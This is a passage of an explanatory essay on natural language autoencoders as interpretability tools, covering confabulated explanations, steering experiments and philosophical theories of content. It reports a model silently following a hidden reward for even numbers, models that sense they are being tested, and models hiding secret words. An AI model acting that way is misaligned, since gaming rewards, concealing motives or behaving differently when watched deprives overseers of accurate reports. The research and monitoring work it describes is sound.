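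Nothing in the reconstruction loss requires the English to be true. Imagine a second pair of models that has "blocked" and "open" the wrong way round:

| What the network read | Explanation from the accurate pair | Explanation from the swapped pair | Vector that both pairs rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The door is blocked" | "The door is blocked" | "The door is open" | (0.9, −0.7, 0.2) |
| "The door is open" | "The door is open" | "The door is blocked" | (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) |

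The swapped verbalizer is always wrong, but its partner has learned to decode its output, so both pairs score 0.75. The text doesn't even have to be English to score well. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled while the score kept rising. The summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point keep the explanations readable.

Experiments confirm that the reconstruction score is a poor guide to truth. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained one autoencoder from ordinary starting explanations and another from implausible ones. The final scores were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 0.7 per cent of the second's. The first autoencoder's figure had been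 21 per cent before training for reconstruction, so the training had made its claims less plausible. The judge's reliability is uncertain, though it applied the same standard to both autoencoders.

Something like the swapped pair can also develop without anyone planning it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes simulated tasks in which the researchers knew all the facts. When verbalizers and reconstructors trained together, they consistently came to rely on false wording.

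### Testing the English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the verbalizer's explanations before passing them to the reconstructor, to test whether information was hidden in the choice or order of words. Rewriting should have destroyed any such information, but paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly.

This is good evidence that the reconstructor responds to what the words ordinarily mean, but it would not expose the swapped pair. In French, "The door is open" becomes "La porte est ouverte", and a reconstructor that treats "open" as indicating a blocked door could treat "ouverte" the same way.

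Interventions are a better test. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the explanation contained several references to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two vectors, and added a multiple of it to the model's own activation vector.

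The intervention worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some lines were garbled, such as one about the hunger "of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also notes that the method misses information at layers it does not read.

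Adding a vector connected with mice might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the model's instructions gave a reward for even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the vector at the end of that code, and added the resulting vector difference at that position only. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

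The edit added no words about odd numbers, so the model seems to have used the altered information to choose its answer. The swapped pair would fail a test like this, because changing "open" to "blocked" in its explanation would push the network towards treating the door as open. But the researchers tested only one edit this way, in a setting where small changes to the prompt could change the model's answers. They also could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

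The simplest check is to compare an explanation with the text the model was reading. Explanations often contain *confabulations*, claims that sound right but are false. One explanation of the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. An explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General claims about a text's subject were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for neighbouring words. The reconstruction score improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

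Deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. So the reconstructor is somewhat sensitive to truth, but the results varied too much to check individual claims this way. Anthropic recommends reading explanations for their general themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

Comparing explanations with the text has a further limit, because the target model can be wrong too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Well before the answer, the explanations repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker, although nothing in the message clearly indicated this. These references may have been correct translations of a mistaken state, even though they look like confabulations when read as claims about the user. The model did go on to write in Russian, and the researchers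 later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language, which could have taught the model to guess at a user's "real" language.

### A belief that nobody can check

Researchers often want to know whether a model believes it is being tested, since that belief might change its behavior. There is no record of the model's beliefs to compare the explanations with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make the belief more or less likely and looked for corresponding changes in the explanations.

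They sampled fifty positions from each response and counted the response if any of the fifty explanations indicated that the model suspected a test. They made three comparisons:

- *Tests and ordinary use.* The method flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reports a rate below 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with Claude.
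- *Steering.* On six tests, the researchers pushed the model's internal states towards or away from those it has when a prompt tells it that it is in a test. The rate rose or fell as expected on all six.
- *Realism.* They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, for example by turning an exam question in chemistry into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate never went up, although several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

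This is a sensible way to test for a belief without direct access to it, and the agreement between the three comparisons makes it hard to dismiss the explanations as invention. But a state that tracked only how much a prompt resembled a test could produce the same pattern, even if the model did not believe it was being tested. The researchers conclude only that the measure moves in the same direction as the belief, so a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model is 20 per cent confident.

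### Whose knowledge the translation contains

A translator that is itself a language model may base its answers on facts learned in training instead of on the vector. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two methods older than the autoencoder. Patchscopes inserts a vector into a model without extra training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about vectors.

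The first test used a standard set of questions, such as what currency a country uses. On a Llama model, LIT was right 64 per cent of the time and Patchscopes 38 per cent. The same Llama model also scored 64 per cent when given only the original text and the question. Good results on these questions are therefore no evidence that a translator has read anything from a vector beyond the text.

Li and colleagues then invented people and trained a target model on facts about them, such as their countries and favourite foods. The translator had never seen these facts. When the facts fitted what someone might guess from the people's names, LIT got 72 per cent of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it got 3 per cent right, and its answers matched guesses based on the names better than they matched what the target had learned. When the researchers made up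 the names and the countries as well, it got none right.

They also reversed the arrangement, training the translator but not the target on facts about the invented people. A faithful translator should have had nothing to report, but LIT gave the answers from its own training 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these could have been lucky guesses, but luck is unlikely to explain the higher figures.

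Natural language autoencoders face the same danger, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and contains nearly all the same information. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin tested autoencoders for several publicly available models and found that one model's reconstructor kept much of its score when given explanations from another model's verbalizer. Anurin concluded that the explanations were largely sensible summaries of the preceding text, which would help rebuild a vector but would add little for anyone who could already read the text.

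Verbalizers must do more than summarize the prompt, however. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever writing it. They gave models with different secrets the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words, and applied verbalizers trained on the original models. The explanations contained a model's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of prompt positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8 per cent.

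Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the vectors. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results. Here the verbalizer only had to detect "moon", a word it had already learned, whereas the verbalizers in the earlier experiments had to report facts they had never encountered. A verbalizer may be much better at detecting familiar ideas in a vector than at extracting new information from it.

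### Picking out a vector without describing it

Denamganaï's experiment distinguishes two things a good explanation might do. It might fit its own vector better than it fits other vectors, and it might let a reader tell a true description of the vector from a false one. Training for reconstruction rewards the first but doesn't require the explanation to rule out false descriptions.

The experiment used a publicly available autoencoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and vectors from 40 conversations. To score an explanation, Denamganaï ran it through the reconstructor and measured how closely the direction of the result matched that of the real vector. He compared the explanation written for each vector with eight explanations from other conversations, and the vector's own explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

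The explanation was then compared with versions that another model had edited to make one claim false. In one conversation, the explanation described a user asking about trademark rules, and the edited version replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2 per cent of these comparisons, where guessing would win half. With usable results from only 35 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be between 47 and 73 per cent.

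The reason seems to be that the reconstructor responds mainly to how much of the wording changes. The rebuilt vector was already about 22 degrees from the real one before any edit. Falsifying one claim added only 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees. Like Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Denamganaï found little sign of a private code, since a heavier rewrite by an outside model usually did little damage. So the false claim had almost no effect even though the reconstructor could read the edited explanations.

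An important weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï had to assume the verbalizer's original explanation was true, because nobody can look up the correct description of a vector. If an original claim was already a confabulation, the reconstructor would not be expected to favour it over another falsehood. The 60.2 per cent may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. The result also comes from one small model and covers only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation. The rate might be higher or lower for claims about what a model plans or intends.

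Still, it shows why finding the right vector is weak evidence for a translation. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, had reached the same view. His explanations identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but ordinary probes classified those vectors better.

Later versions may be more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave autoencoders access to several layers and positions at once and reduced the number of false claims. In their tests, all scores rose early in training, but longer training could lower some of the scores for auditing a model.

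In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what such models write. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

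### What Quine, Sellars and a causal theorist could accept

Quine would probably not count any of these autoencoders as a radical translator, a linguist who arrives with no dictionary. The verbalizer is more like a bilingual speaker, because it begins as a copy of the model it translates and learns its style from English summaries. Quine thought bilinguals could pair the same two languages in different ways, and Zhang and Turner's autoencoders reached nearly equal reconstruction scores with very different explanations. But this is not yet indeterminacy in Quine's sense, because reconstruction is only a small part of the available evidence. Comparing the explanations with the text, or using them to steer the model, could show that one autoencoder was better.

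He could accept that an explanation containing "rabbit" helps us predict and change how a line will end, but he would deny that this settles whether the vector is about rabbits or rabbit stages. The explanation is in English, and the same question applies to the word "rabbit" in it.

Sellars would see the reconstruction score as evidence of something closer to picturing than to meaning. A record player can rebuild music from a groove without the groove being a statement about the music, and a reconstructor can rebuild a vector from a text that contains false claims. He would care more about the steering experiments, because they test one part of a state's role, its effects. If the vector at the line break leads the model to end the next line with "rabbit", and changing it leads to "mouse", then it works somewhat like the intention "I shall end with 'rabbit'". The evaluation study adds evidence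 about a state's causes by showing which prompts produce it. But an explanation can contain nine or ten claims, and researchers have tested very few of them in either way.

A causal theorist in Dretske's tradition could accept that the explanations carry information about the vectors, since they identified the right vector every time in Denamganaï's comparisons. Torrielli and colleagues' results also show that the vectors carry information about the secret words. But as with the robot's light sensor, a state can carry information about something without having that thing as its content.

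Millikan's theory raises a different difficulty, because the content of the target's states would depend on what the target's own training selected them for, and the autoencoder has no access to that history. The autoencoder's training kept whatever wording helped to rebuild the vector, and "trademark" can help do that even if the conversation was about copyright. On this theory, the Russian answers are among the best evidence that an explanation was right, because the researchers went back to the training data and found examples that could have produced the state.
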